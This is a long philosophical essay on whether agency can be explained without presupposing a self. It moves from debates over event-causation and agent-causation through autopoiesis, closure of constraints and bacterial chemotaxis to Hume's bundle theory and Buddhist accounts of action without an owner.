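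Himmelreich's *The Disappearing Agent as an Exclusion Problem* traces the complaint back to the 1960s. Taylor, for instance, wrote in 1966 that he is never identical with any of the events or states that philosophers propose as the real causes of his acts. Himmelreich reconstructs the argument from two assumptions, that people themselves cause the result when they act and that if they cause it, events don't. When you pick up a cup, the causes seem to include you, your wanting the cup and the firing of your neurons, and we have to choose between them only if we accept the second assumption.

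There seems to be little reason to think that describing the events involved in an action makes the agent disappear. A brick can break a window, and the brick's hitting the glass can break it too, without the two competing as causes. Clarke makes a similar point about water dissolving sugar. If describing events made agents disappear, it should make solvents disappear too.

Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, sees a more basic problem than competition between causes. She argues that no list of mental states, however long, would put the agent back into the theory. Part of her case concerns things people do by not moving. A woman who doesn't want to be disturbed may intentionally let the telephone ring, but her desire causes no bodily movement. A defender of the standard theory can reply that her desire explains why she stayed in her chair. That seems right, but then the theory can't define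 all agency in terms of bodily movements.

Hornsby's broader argument concerns the point of view from which the theory describes people. In *Agency and Alienation*, she imagines that Jane has learned all about the electrochemistry that makes an arm go up, from an account that never mentions an organism. Jane understands how the arm came to rise, but not what it is for someone to raise it. On Hornsby's view, an action just is a person's doing something, so if we begin with events that include no people, we can't find the people by looking more closely or by adding another event.

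Jane has missed something, as Hornsby says, but her ignorance doesn't show that the events she knows about are not someone's raising an arm. A person who knew how every vehicle was moving, from an account that never mentioned traffic jams, could also fail to notice a jam. Hornsby proposes that people raise an arm intentionally when, in trying to raise it, they exercise their capacity to raise it, so that it rises because they try. She admits that this is circular, so, like Fulda's interdefined terms, it can't explain how agents arise from things that aren't agents.

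Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, directs the objection more narrowly, at the view that free choices are caused by earlier events that don't determine them. In an example he takes from Mark Balaguer, Ralph must decide whether to stay in Mayberry, where he hopes to marry Robbi Anna, or move to New York, where he hopes to play for the Giants. His reasons are equally strong on both sides, so his beliefs and desires make the two decisions equally likely. Ralph chooses New York. According to this view, only events such as his having those beliefs and desires could have influenced the choice, and they left it open. Pereboom concludes that nothing about Ralph settled where he would go.

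Balaguer replies that if we could replay the decision a hundred times, Ralph would choose each city about fifty times, but Ralph would be the one choosing every time. Clarke likewise suggests that Ralph settles the matter simply by deciding. Pereboom doesn't think this is enough, because settling a matter is a way of controlling it, and on this theory control depends on what causes the decision. He seems to be right that nothing in the causes favours New York. But this is a problem only for undetermined choices. Pereboom allows that if our motives determine what we do, perfect ties may hardly ever happen, and that a person could break one with something like a mental throw of the dice.

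### Making the agent basic

Others conclude that the agent must be a cause in its own right. In the 1960s Roderick Chisholm revived agent-causation, the idea that a person, and not any event in that person, causes something to happen. He compared the agent to an unmoved mover, because he thought that when people act, they cause events in their brains and nothing causes them to do so. In Timothy O'Connor's version, an action is an agent's causing of something, such as the formation of an intention, so the agent is part of the action and doesn't have to cause it as well. Both versions include what Pereboom says the event theory lacks, because in both Ralph himself settles where he will live.

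In *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012), Helen Steward argues that agents settle how their bodies move, and that many animals are agents. A cat on a wall may settle whether and when it jumps down. Steward thinks that if events long before the cat was born had already fixed the time of the jump, the cat would have nothing left to settle. She concludes that agency is incompatible with determinism. Pereboom disagrees. He thinks an agent can make a difference to what happens even if everything is determined, because it would often have acted differently if its reasons had been different. An advantage of Steward's view is that it doesn't model all agency on human deliberation.

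Davidson doubted that agent-causation explains anything. Suppose a woman moves her finger, and we say that she caused the movement. If her causing it was a separate, earlier event, it either was another action or wasn't something she did. In the first case we have to explain that action too, and in the second the causing is more obscure than agency itself. If it wasn't a separate event, saying that she caused the movement adds nothing to saying that she moved her finger. O'Connor can accept that the causing and the action are the same, but he then has to treat the causing as basic.

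If an agent rather than an event causes an action, it is hard to explain why the action happened when it did, an objection C. D. Broad raised in the 1930s. When a brick breaks a window at noon, we can explain the timing by saying that the brick hit the glass at noon. But a woman who moves her finger at noon also existed a minute earlier, with the same power to move it. If a change in what she wanted explains the timing, then the explanation is again an event, and if nothing about her changed, the timing has no explanation.

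It is also unclear why the agent does one thing and not another. Clarke imagines two worlds with the same history until a woman makes a decision. In both, she judges the same course of action best. In one she causes a decision to follow it, and in the other she causes the opposite decision. Nothing about her beforehand explains the difference, so it looks like luck. Pereboom thinks an agent-causalist can answer this, because she exercises her control in the causing itself. But that doesn't explain why she exercised it as she did. Ralph's choice of New York is no less mysterious if Ralph caused it as a substance than if his desires caused it by chance.

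Although Pereboom thinks that agent-causation would give people the control that moral responsibility requires, he doubts that anyone has it. Suppose the laws of physics imply that a certain kind of event in the brain happens 32 per cent of the time. If agents freely decide whether these events happen, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if their decisions, over a large number of cases, always came out close to 32 per cent. (Ned Markosian and Dana Nelkin avoid this conflict by allowing that earlier events determine what an agent-cause does.)

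Agent-causation explicitly assumes the kind of self that a physical or computational explanation would have to account for, although this self is the whole person and not a homunculus inside. O'Connor thinks that agents with the power to cause actions in this way emerge from suitably organised matter. But if that power is basic, we can't learn how an agent uses it from how the matter is organised.

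### Finding a part that plays the agent's role

Velleman didn't accept agent-causation as basic. He wanted to find something in the mind that does what we expect an agent to do. Harry Frankfurt had suggested in 1971 that people identify with a desire when they want it to move them to act. An unwilling addict, for example, wants the drug but doesn't want to act on that desire. But people can feel estranged from their desires about their desires too, and adding further levels only postpones the problem.

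Velleman therefore looked for a motive that people can't step back from while deliberating, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. This desire already moves someone who asks whether to give in to anger, and it also moves someone who looks for reasons to reject the desire itself. It adds its force to whichever motives seem to provide the strongest reasons. Velleman argued that when this happens, the agent has truly intervened, because the desire plays the agent's role.

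Hornsby thinks this puts a surrogate for a human being inside the human being. She is right if the desire has to examine the reasons, compare them and choose between them, since it would then be a small deliberator. But Velleman could say that other processes compare the reasons and that the desire only strengthens the motive that comes out ahead. He understood reasons as considerations that make an action intelligible to the person doing it, so the desire could be little more than a push towards doing what makes sense. Such a desire is much simpler than a person, and the proposal avoids the regress if the processes that do the comparing are simpler too. Velleman outlines this mechanism but doesn't show how those processes work.

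Pereboom objects on different grounds. Ralph's reasons are tied, so a desire to act on the best reasons favours neither city. If that desire plays the role of the agent, Ralph can't settle where to live. It seems Velleman could reply that the desire at least favours choosing over dithering, and that chance can determine which city Ralph chooses. Hornsby also finds it odd that the standard theory is adequate for the addicted and the depressed but needs an extra motive for everyone else. Someone who puts on a coat and buys a newspaper on the way to the bus hardly deliberates, but nothing seems to be missing from the action.

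### Grounding the agent in its mental states

Robert Wallace, in *Agency: Let's Mind What's Fundamental*, agrees with Velleman that the agent's causing depends on mental states, but objects to letting one of them stand in for the agent. If "Ralph decided" only translates into a statement about Ralph's motives, we can't tell whether Ralph causes anything or only his motives do. Wallace instead says that the states ground the agent. Some things ground another when it exists because of them, although it may not be identical with them. For example, dancers' movements ground a ballet, which is neither identical with the dancers nor an extra performer on the stage. In the same way, the agent's causing an action is grounded in mental states' causing it, and is no less real for that. So Taylor can be right that he isn't identical with any of his mental states, even if he isn't a cause over and above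 them.

Wallace also sketches what goes wrong with Davidson's climber. The fear that opens the climber's hand is insensitive to most of the rest of his mind, so he can't affect what it does. Wallace compares this to a compulsion to check that the gas is off. Someone may have the compulsion because they care about their family, and may even approve of checking, but they will check whatever else they think. In Wallace's view, people are agents with respect to what they do when enough of their psychology can affect it.

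Wallace's account doesn't introduce a homunculus, because being sensitive to other mental states isn't the same as being an agent who considers them. But his test may exclude some intentional actions. A hiker who runs from a bear in terror might be unmoved by every argument for standing still, yet the hiker runs away intentionally. Wallace can answer that control comes in degrees, though he doesn't say how much is enough. He also assumes there is a person who has the mental states, and explains when that person is an agent. Grounding means that the agent's causing an action depends on the mental states' causing it, but psychologists and neuroscientists still have to explain how the states cause it.

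### How acting feels

Part of the appeal of agent-causation comes from experience. Pereboom reports Terry Horgan's argument that when you raise your arm and clench your fist, you seem to be moving them yourself, not feeling a wish and then waiting passively while it moves your hand. Martine Nida-Rümelin adds that if you raise your arm slowly, you don't feel a continuing causal connection between your intention and the arm.

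A defender of the standard theory can reply that this describes how acting feels rather than what it is. People need their retinas to read, but don't notice them working. Not feeling that a desire causes a movement is also different from feeling that nothing but oneself causes it. Even if acting did feel like that, we would need a reason to think the feeling is accurate about what causes the action. I find this a convincing answer to Horgan, but it doesn't answer Pereboom's argument about Ralph, which concerns what settles a choice rather than what choosing feels like.

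The reply also leaves one kind of self unexplained, because if acting only feels as though it comes from an agent-cause, someone still has that feeling. Explaining the feeling by an inner spectator who watches the arm go up would introduce a homunculus. The reply can avoid this, but it then needs another account of the feeling, such as the theory that the brain builds a model of a self.

### Frankfurt's spider

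In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt compared a spider walking with a spider whose legs a boy moves in the same pattern by pulling strings. Only the first spider is moving its legs. No one thinks it deliberates, so it can't be acting because of a desire to act in accordance with reasons. Its walking is a clear case of minimal action, which humans share with many other animals. In full human action, people can also question their motives and reject some of them. Velleman's theory is about full human action, so even if it succeeded completely, it wouldn't explain the difference between the two spiders.

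Frankfurt's answer was that the walking spider guides its movements, meaning that it is in a position to adjust them if something interferes. It needn't make any adjustments, just as a driver coasting downhill can be guiding the car without touching the controls, provided the driver is ready to step in. The idea of guidance also helps with the climber, who wasn't guiding his hand when it opened.

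But Frankfurt noticed that some purposive movements are not guided by the animal that makes them. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen, which helps the person see. A mechanism in the body guides this movement, and the person doesn't. Mechanisms in the spider's body also guide its legs, so we need to explain why the whole spider counts as guiding them. If we say that something in the spider uses the mechanisms, we have posited a homunculus.

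We could instead look at how the mechanisms are connected to the rest of the animal. Where a spider walks may depend on whether it is hungry, what it has touched and whether something is chasing it, while the size of a pupil depends mostly on the light. This approach extends Wallace's idea of sensitivity to animals that may have no reasons to consider, but it has to explain what makes the parts one animal, with needs that its movements can serve. The same question arises for a bacterium, which has no beliefs or desires for Davidson's theory to start from.

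## Organisms that produce and maintain themselves (1972 onwards)

A theory of agency has to explain what makes the mechanisms in a spider or bacterium one organism with needs of its own. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that an organism is a single thing because its processes keep producing it. They named this kind of organisation autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production".

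### A cell that makes its own edge

An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components those processes depend on, including the boundary between the network and its surroundings. The standard example is a cell. Reactions inside it make fatty molecules called lipids, which line up to form a membrane that would eventually fail without new lipids. The membrane keeps the reacting chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue, so if it burst, the cell would stop making lipids.

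In 1974 Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe published a computer model of such a loop. Particles wander over a grid, and a catalyst turns pairs of them into links. The links join into chains and sometimes fall apart again. When a chain happens to close around the catalyst, the raw particles can still get in, but the loose links can't get out. So when a link in the chain decays, there is often a spare one nearby to fill the gap. No particle has the job of looking after the membrane, because all any of them does is move, join or decay. (Nothing in the model makes the catalyst, however, so it doesn't produce all its own components.)

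The theory therefore explains how a bounded system arises instead of assuming one. But Maturana and Varela didn't think this gave cells goals. As García-Valdecasas (2021) recounts in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, they called living systems "purposeless" machines and held that purposes belong to an observer's description. A biologist may say that a cell makes lipids to mend its membrane, but the chemistry would be the same if nobody described it that way.

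Varela later changed his mind. *Life after Kant* (Weber and Varela 2002), published after Varela's death, combined autopoiesis with Jonas's account of metabolism and argued that organisms really do have purposes. It calls organisms "subjects having purposes" and openly tries to bring value and subjectivity back into biology. The purposes now belong to a subject, but it isn't clear that autopoiesis has explained that subject. The 1974 loop of links and catalyst contains no subject, and adding that the loop has a point of view doesn't change the description of it. According to García-Valdecasas, the philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo thought the article was most useful for identifying what needs explaining, and that the explanation itself should use purely descriptive terms.

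### Doing better and doing worse

Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis is all or nothing. Suppose a cell dies when it runs out of energy. One cell has ninety units and is gaining more, while another has two and is losing one every hour. Both are currently producing themselves, so they are equally autopoietic. An observer can see that the second cell is in trouble, but the theory gives no basis for saying that it is doing badly by its own standards.

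Di Paolo's solution was to add adaptivity. When an adaptive system is approaching the limit of what it can survive, it acts to slow or reverse the trend before it reaches that limit. The difference between better and worse then affects what happens inside the system, whether or not anyone is watching. Ashby's homeostat also responded to limits, but only to ones he had chosen for it.

An enzyme can monitor how close a cell is to breaking down, so the cell does not need a homunculus to do it. Animal cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP. When a cell uses ATP faster than it makes it, a related molecule, AMP, builds up. AMP activates an enzyme that slows down the production of fats and proteins and speeds up the burning of fuel. The enzyme is much simpler than the cell and responds only to the molecules that bind to it.

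This mechanism can also fail without killing the cell. Some drugs imitate AMP, and they can make a cell with plenty of energy behave as if it were running short. The cell then cuts back on building new molecules when it has no need to.

Adaptivity alone can't give a system goals of its own. A robot vacuum cleaner drives back to its dock when the battery is low, so it also reacts to a trend before reaching a limit. But it doesn't fall apart when the battery runs out, and its manufacturer chose the battery level at which it turns back. Di Paolo's proposal requires both that a system would fall apart if it stopped producing itself and that it can respond to how close it is to falling apart.

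### Which circles count

Many cycles don't maintain themselves in any interesting sense. In the water cycle, rain runs through rivers to the sea, where water evaporates and forms more rain. Mossio and Bich (2014) argue in *What makes biological organisation teleological?* that a cycle like this is merely a chain of transformations if outside conditions are enough to determine how it runs. The sun and the shape of the land largely determine how the water cycle runs. A cell, by contrast, makes many of the structures that determine how its own processes run.

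The mathematician Maël Montévil and the philosopher Matteo Mossio made this contrast precise in 2015 with the idea of closure of constraints. A constraint is a structure that channels a process and stays unchanged during it. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, gives the examples of a pipe directing water and an enzyme enabling a reaction. The sugar that a cell burns is not a constraint on the burning, because the burning uses it up.

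One constraint depends on another if the second channels a process that produces or repairs the first. A set of constraints is closed if each member depends on at least one other member and at least one other member depends on it. Three parts of a cell are enough to show how this works:

- An enzyme speeds up a step in the production of lipids, so the membrane depends on the enzyme.
- The membrane holds in the materials from which the cell builds its ribosomes, so the ribosomes depend on the membrane.
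- The ribosomes link amino acids together to make the enzyme, so the enzyme depends on the ribosomes.

An enzyme can take part in many reactions a second and come out of each one unchanged. Over hours or days it deteriorates or becomes diluted as the cell grows, and the cell has to make more. The same enzyme is therefore a constraint on a short timescale and a product on a longer one. This makes the circular dependence harmless, because no enzyme has to exist before itself, just as no spark in a car engine has to cause itself.

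"Closure" applies only to the way the constraints depend on one another. The cell is still open to food, heat and waste, and it relies on many constraints that it doesn't make, such as the wall of the gut it lives in. (The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen thought that a related kind of closure puts organisms beyond what computers can simulate, which is disputed.)

A candle has constraints too. Its wick draws up melted wax and stays much the same while any particular drop is climbing. But the candle maker supplied the wick, and the flame slowly burns it away. The closest the flame comes to making its own constraint is its current of rising air. That is a single pattern sustaining itself, whereas closure needs several constraints doing different jobs for one another. Mossio and Bich report that theorists disagree about whether a single self-sustaining pattern counts as closure in a weaker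 sense. They accept that if such patterns do constrain themselves, then there are purposes outside biology.

Bich, who helped develop the theory of closure, now finds it too narrow because it concentrates on how organisms make and replace their parts. Organisms also have to control which of their processes run, and when. For example, *E. coli* normally blocks the genes for digesting lactose, the sugar in milk, with a protein that sits on the DNA. When lactose is present, a product of it binds to the protein and makes it release the DNA. If glucose is also scarce, a second protein helps switch the genes on at full strength. A cell without this control could have perfect closure and still waste resources on enzymes it didn't need. Bich therefore wants to base the purposes of organisms on regulation as well as production, which brings closure closer to Di Paolo's adaptivity.

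### From closure to purpose

Mossio and Bich derive purposes from closure. An organism's activity helps to bring about the conditions it needs in order to exist, so what it does partly explains why it still exists. Explaining a thing by what it does is teleological, and since what the organism does is keep itself in existence, its goal is its own continued existence. A knife also exists because of what it does, but what it does is cut things for people who are not part of it. Its purpose is therefore extrinsic, whereas the organism's is intrinsic.

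Natural selection provides a similar loop, in which hearts exist because of what hearts do, but that loop runs through many generations, whereas closure runs through a single organism in the present. On the closure account, if lightning produced Swampman, his heart would have the function of pumping blood as soon as its pumping helped to maintain the rest of him. The first bacterial enzyme to break down an antibiotic would also have a function straight away. Closure easily explains these cases, which were the hardest for the selected-effects theory to explain.

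Mossio and Bich go further and claim that selection presupposes organisms that already maintain themselves. RNA that evolves in a test tube is a counterexample, but organisational theorists need only the weaker claim that selection explains where a heart came from and closure explains what it is doing for the animal now.

García-Valdecasas objects that some non-living chemistry meets the definition of autopoiesis but has no purposes. His example is autocatalysis, in which the products of a reaction speed up the reaction. A case from 1992 is close to the definition, because the product also forms a boundary. Pascale Bachmann, Pier Luigi Luisi and Jacques Lang started with an oily liquid that reacts slowly with alkaline water to form a kind of soap. Once there is enough soap, its molecules gather into tiny balls, which speed up the reaction.

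Closure excludes the soap balls, because they contain only one kind of constraint. Lincoln and Joyce's RNA enzymes are a harder case. Each enzyme makes the other and is unchanged by the reaction it speeds up, so the two depend on each other and meet the bare definition of closure. A defender can reply that the two enzymes do nearly the same job, that nothing holds them together, and that they make new copies without repairing old ones. All of this is true, but it adds requirements to the definition that come from our knowledge of what cells are like. The other option is to admit that purposes begin in a very small way, with chemistry that nobody would call alive. That seems more honest, since it would be surprising if a gradual origin of life had involved a sudden origin of goals.

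### Deacon's autogen

García-Valdecasas also doubts that closure identifies anyone who benefits. He argues that self-organising processes tend to use up their sources of energy as fast as they can. For example, a fiercer flame burns up its candle sooner. Physicists dispute whether this holds in general, but if it does, such a process is organised to destroy the conditions it needs, and it would be odd to say that it acts for its own good.

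He prefers a model by the anthropologist and neuroscientist Terrence Deacon. Deacon's "autogen" is a hypothetical particle, about as complicated as a simple virus, that combines two chemical processes. In the first, a few molecules act as catalysts, speeding up one another's production. They would normally continue until they had used up the raw materials or drifted apart. In the second, molecules of another kind assemble themselves into a closed shell, as the proteins of many viruses do. This would normally continue until none were left nearby. Deacon supposes that the first process releases shell molecules as a by-product, so shells tend to form near the catalysts and enclose them.

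Once a shell has closed, the reactions inside run out of raw materials and stop, and the particle can stay like this for a long time. If it breaks open where there are raw materials, the catalysts spill out and make more catalysts and more shell, and the particle re-forms. Sometimes there is enough material to form two particles. Catalyst production and shell formation would each run down alone, but here each prevents the other from doing so before the particle is complete.

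The autogen illustrates well how something could come to restore its own organisation without a subject or a designer. Whether it has a better claim to goals than a cell's network of constraints is less clear. Its catalysts depend on the shell to keep them together, and the shell depends on the catalysts, so over a long enough period the autogen seems to have closure too. When intact, it does no work and lasts only as a rock does. Deacon's supporters see the beneficiary in the pattern that gets restored, but a sceptic can ask why restoration is good for an autogen, just as they can for a flame or a cell.

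### Three conditions for acting

A cell could produce itself perfectly well and never do anything to its surroundings. *Cognition from life* points out that an autopoietic system may have no control over how it interacts with its environment, and that having such control is what turns it into an agent. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) list three conditions for agency:

- Individuality: the system distinguishes itself from its surroundings by its own activity.
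- Asymmetry: the system, and not just the environment, regulates how the two affect each other.
- Normativity: the system regulates this exchange according to a norm that comes from its own organisation, so that it can succeed or fail.

A thermostat doesn't meet the first condition, because somebody else made it and drew its boundary. The second condition makes a better distinction than the 1943 classification, which counted a soaring bird as passive. The bird tilts its wings and so controls what the wind does to it.

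*E. coli* meets the first two conditions fairly clearly. It builds its own membrane, and it affects which chemicals it encounters by changing how often it tumbles. Whether it meets the third depends on how its short memory works.

While sugar is making the enzyme CheA less active, a second enzyme keeps attaching small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to the cell's receptors, and these make CheA more active. A third enzyme removes the tags, and it works faster when CheA is active. In a simplified model, let *a* be the activity of CheA, *m* the effect of the tags and *s* the effect of the sugar:

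a = m − s

change in m = k × (1 − a)

Here *k* sets how quickly the tags change. With no sugar, the system settles at m = 1 and a = 1. If the sugar rises so that s = 0.5, activity immediately falls to 0.5 and the cell swims straight for longer. Tags then accumulate until m = 1.5, when activity is back at 1 and the cell tumbles as often as before. If the sugar then disappears, activity jumps to 1.5 and the cell tumbles more often.

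Activity always returns to 1, whatever the steady level of sugar. Engineers use the same method to remove the lasting error that a simple thermostat leaves. The tags are the cell's short-term memory, and they build up or disappear until only a further change in sugar will affect how the cell swims.

In the 1960s the biochemist Julius Adler found that mutant bacteria that cannot digest galactose still swim towards it, so the circuit that controls their swimming does not depend on whether the sugar benefits the cell. The mutants' receptors and motors work normally, and on the selected-effects theory every part of the circuit is performing its function. Yet the mutants use energy chasing galactose and get nothing from it. On the organisational theory, something has gone wrong because this swimming no longer helps to maintain the cell.

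An ordinary cell does use the sugar to maintain its motors, so swimming contributes to its survival, but its metabolism doesn't control where it swims. In some other cases, metabolism does affect the direction. *E. coli* also has a receptor, Aer, that responds to the state of the machinery that extracts energy from the cell's food, so the cell tends to move to places where that machinery runs well. In 2010 Matthew Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo published a computer model of a bacterium that steered only by how well its metabolism was running. It could move towards any substance that helped its metabolism and away from one that interfered, without a special receptor for either.

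This difference affects whether the standard a bacterium follows comes from its own metabolism or from evolution. If metabolism steers the cell, the same process determines what counts as food and where the cell goes, so a change in the chemistry also changes the behaviour. Evolution matched a fixed receptor to the cell's needs in advance, and a cell steered by one cannot correct the match. Both kinds of swimming can succeed or fail by the standard of self-maintenance, but only a cell steered by its metabolism responds when it fails. How much of an agent a bacterium is therefore seems to depend on which of its receptors controls its swimming.

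The three conditions don't solve Frankfurt's problem about pupils. A widening pupil regulates how much light gets in, and seeing in the dark may keep a person alive. The pupil's muscles also belong to the same closed network as the leg muscles. Closure can explain why a spider's leg mechanisms all belong to one animal, but it also implies that the whole organism widens its pupils, so it doesn't explain the difference Frankfurt saw between that and walking.

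### Does the whole do anything?

In *Biological agency* (2025), James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne argue that biologists should stop attributing control to whole organisms, because biologists who look closer will always find a part that is in control. A small group of neurons in the brain largely sets a mammal's daily rhythm, even though the rhythm looks like something the whole animal does. A limited set of genes and proteins regulates the stages of yeast cell division. An experiment also could not show that the whole was responsible, since nobody can alter a whole cell without altering at least one of its parts.

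According to Quanta Magazine (2026), DiFrisco thinks that agency is a psychological concept, and that extending it to all of biology risks attributing hidden self-awareness to every living thing. This would be a serious objection to Weber and Varela, who do make every organism a subject, but it has less force against closure, which is defined only in terms of structures, processes and timescales. In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, Ball complains that DiFrisco and Gawne have chosen too broad a target. He agrees that anyone who thinks mechanisms and natural selection can't explain agency would need very good evidence.

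Cuciniello answers that organisational theorists use "the whole" to mean the network of dependences among an organism's parts, not something that acts on those parts. When they say that the heart depends on the whole, they mean that it depends on the lungs, the blood vessels and other parts that in turn depend on it. DiFrisco and Gawne call this a defensible kind of holism, but add that if we can explain everything about such a network without mentioning agency, we don't need the word. Fulda makes a similar complaint from the opposite side, that the theory fits agency in among physical causes but leaves it with nothing to explain.

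This complaint is encouraging for anyone asking whether agency can be explained without presupposing a self, because an explanation of agency should not rely on agency. Biologists kept talking about heat after physicists explained it by the motion of molecules, and whether they should also keep the word "agency" once it has been explained is a question of convenience.

The philosopher Thomas Teufel has a deeper objection, which is that nothing can be cause and effect of itself, as Kant's natural purposes were supposed to be. As Cuciniello reports it, he sets three requirements for any theory that tries to make sense of this idea within ordinary mechanism:

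- The whole that acts must come before the parts it affects.
- The whole that acts must be the same whole as the one that results.
- Nothing may cause its own causes.

Teufel assumes that a whole is made up of its parts and becomes a different whole if they change. Suppose a cell replaces some enzymes between Monday and Tuesday. If Tuesday's cell is a different whole, one thing has produced another, which Teufel says looks like ordinary mechanism. If it is the same whole, it is among the causes of its own causes. The only alternative is to identify the cell with something other than its parts, which Teufel doesn't think a naturalist can do.

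Cuciniello rejects the assumption about parts. In her view, the cell is the same on Tuesday because the same relations hold between its constraints, even though the molecules are different. Monday's cell affects the new enzymes through its organisation, and Tuesday's cell continues that organisation. She also argues that it is a mistake to put the constraints in order and ask which acted first, because they work on different timescales. The heart supplies the lungs with blood while the lungs supply the heart with oxygen, and over any long period each supports the other throughout.

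This seems right about the parts. If replacing a component always produced a new whole, repairing a car would be impossible. But the same relations aren't quite enough to make something the same organism. When a bacterium divides, both daughters have their mother's organisation, and they can't both be the mother. We also need a continuous history connecting the earlier cell to the later one. Even then, Teufel could say that this is only mechanism, with each stage of a process bringing about the next. An organisational theorist can agree, because the aim was to show how a mechanism could have purposes. We do lose the strict sense of "cause of itself", but it isn't obvious that purposes needed it.

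Cuciniello thinks her answer succeeds only for organisms that stay much the same. A caterpillar's constraints depend on one another differently from a moth's. If the caterpillar's goal is to maintain its present organisation, it is hard to see why it should dissolve most of its body in a cocoon. Leonardo Bich and Derek Skillings have argued that each stage of development has its own goal of maintaining that stage's organisation, and that regulation takes the organism from one stage to the next. Cuciniello points out that an organism would then have to give up its goal repeatedly in order to develop.

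Alternatively, the mechanisms of regulation could set the goals, including the goal of becoming a moth. But they would do so because they evolved to, and Cuciniello concedes that regulation may then be setting goals "on behalf of" natural selection. In that case the caterpillar's purposes are less its own than the theory was meant to show. She tentatively suggests that the self-maintaining system might be something that outlasts the individual, such as a lineage. That would explain metamorphosis, but it would also move the goal from the organism to its lineage, where the selected-effects theory already places it.

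### Is it good to go on existing?

Male antechinuses, small Australian marsupials, mate so frantically in the breeding season that they develop ulcers and infections and die soon afterwards. DiFrisco and Gawne note that males kept away from females live longer. If an organism's only goal is to maintain itself, every normal male antechinus fails badly. Organisational theorists can reply that reproduction maintains an organisation that extends over generations, but this again makes the lineage the beneficiary, even though the individual male is harmed.

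Even for an organism that only looks after itself, needing something does not by itself show that the thing needed is good. A cell needs sugar to continue, but a rumour also needs people to repeat it. To get from "it will end unless this happens" to "this ought to happen", we have to add that its continuing is worth something, at least to itself.

One response is that nothing needs to be added. An organism exists only as long as it meets certain conditions, so any organism that exists has met this standard so far. This explains why survival is a less arbitrary standard for a cell than 20 degrees is for a thermostat, since nobody can reset a cell to thrive on falling apart. It also explains why death isn't a goal even though every animal dies, since being dead does nothing to maintain an animal's organisation.

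That gives us a standard that belongs to the organism, in that the organism's own make-up fixes it. This is probably enough for a biologist who wants to tell a working membrane from a leaking one, but it doesn't show that the organism has any stake in meeting the standard. Weber and Varela close this gap by making the organism a subject with a perspective, and García-Valdecasas does so by requiring a beneficiary. But Jonas's difficulty with the flame remains, because closure explains how something is maintained and not why being maintained should matter to it.

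A person with a serious illness can dread dying because she has some idea of herself and of a future she may not be in. *E. coli* can be in danger and respond to it without any representation of itself.

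## The self as a model the brain builds (1980s onwards)

A person can dread her own death, and so have an idea of herself, without anything inside her matching that idea. Since the 1980s several philosophers have argued that the self is something the brain represents, much as it represents the position of an arm. If they are right, a theory of agency has to explain how this representation arises and what it does, but doesn't have to find an inner owner of thoughts and actions. Thinkers in India and Scotland denied that such an owner exists long before anyone could suggest how a brain might represent one.

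### Hume's bundle of perceptions

The Scottish philosopher David Hume reported in *Of personal identity*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), that whenever he looked for himself he found only some particular perception, such as heat, pain or love. He thought that every real idea comes from an impression, and that the idea of a lasting self would need an impression that stayed the same throughout a person's life. He found no such impression, and concluded that people are "nothing but a bundle or collection of different perceptions". He compared the mind to a theatre in which perceptions come and go, but warned against imagining a stage on which they appear.

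Hume also explained why people believe otherwise. When thought passes easily along a series of related things, we mistake the series for one lasting thing. We call a ship the same ship after most of its timber has been replaced, partly because its parts still serve a common purpose. We do this even more readily with plants and animals, whose parts also depend on one another. Hume thought this mutual dependence only made the mistake easier, but fifty years later Kant made it central to his account of organisms. The perceptions in a mind resemble one another, partly because memory copies earlier ones, and they also cause one another. So we treat them as belonging to one self, though Hume called the identity we give them "fictitious".

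A mistake seems to need someone to make it. Hume can answer that the mistaken belief is just another perception in the bundle, caused by other perceptions. This avoids a homunculus but doesn't explain what makes perceptions one bundle. Causation can't be enough, because what one person says causes perceptions in other people. In an appendix published in 1740, Hume admitted that he couldn't explain what unites our perceptions. Cottrell (2015), in *Minds, Composition, and Hume's Skepticism in the Appendix*, reads Hume's original claim as qualified to say that a mind is a bundle as far as we can conceive it. A modern theorist can say that perceptions belong together if the same brain produces them, but Hume was trying to describe the mind from perceptions alone.

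### Actions without an owner

The Buddha taught in India around the fifth century BCE. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Buddha*, later Buddhist philosophers understood him to mean that a person is a causal series of impermanent physical and mental elements, with nothing that owns them. On one interpretation, his argument about control assumes that a controller can't act on itself, just as a knife can't cut itself. But people can want to change any of their bodily or mental states, so none of those states can be the controller.

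Philosophers of the rival Sāṃkhya school drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if people can control every part of themselves that they can observe, the controller must be a self that nobody observes. A Buddhist can reply that different parts do the controlling at different times, so every part can be controlled by others without any one part controlling them all. Fear of illness may overcome someone's wish to smoke today, and a friend's encouragement may overcome the fear tomorrow. The philosopher Mark Siderits calls this a "shifting coalition".

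Buddhists still find it useful to talk about people. Their standard comparison is to a chariot, which is only an arrangement of wheels, axle and other parts that we find convenient to name. Talking about people is useful because a series of mental states that treats its later members as "me" is less likely to smoke now and suffer for it later. Siderits takes the same approach to action. It is conventionally true that a person causes an action, much as agent-causation theories claim, but ultimately an intention causes a movement and nobody owns either. Coseru, in *Freedom from responsibility*, objects that solutions of this kind make ethical conduct indistinguishable from merely pragmatic acts. If nobody ultimately deserves blame, we blame people only because it does some good. That may be a serious problem, but it doesn't make the explanation of action circular.

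Chadha and Nichols, in *Self-Control without a Self*, prefer not to rely on conventional persons, since on the Buddhist view they don't cause anything. They cite the philosopher Vasubandhu, who traced an action from recollection through interest, consideration, effort and energy, and then asked what was left for a self to do. They explain self-control as a competition between desires, and borrow a comparison from Alex Watson. The winner of a race is whoever crosses the line first, and no referee has to choose which runner to let across. Likewise, a novice monk resists temptation if his desire to keep his vow is stronger than his desire to break it. (Chadha and Nichols add that, for a Buddhist, this counts as self-control only because the winning desire fits Buddhist values.)

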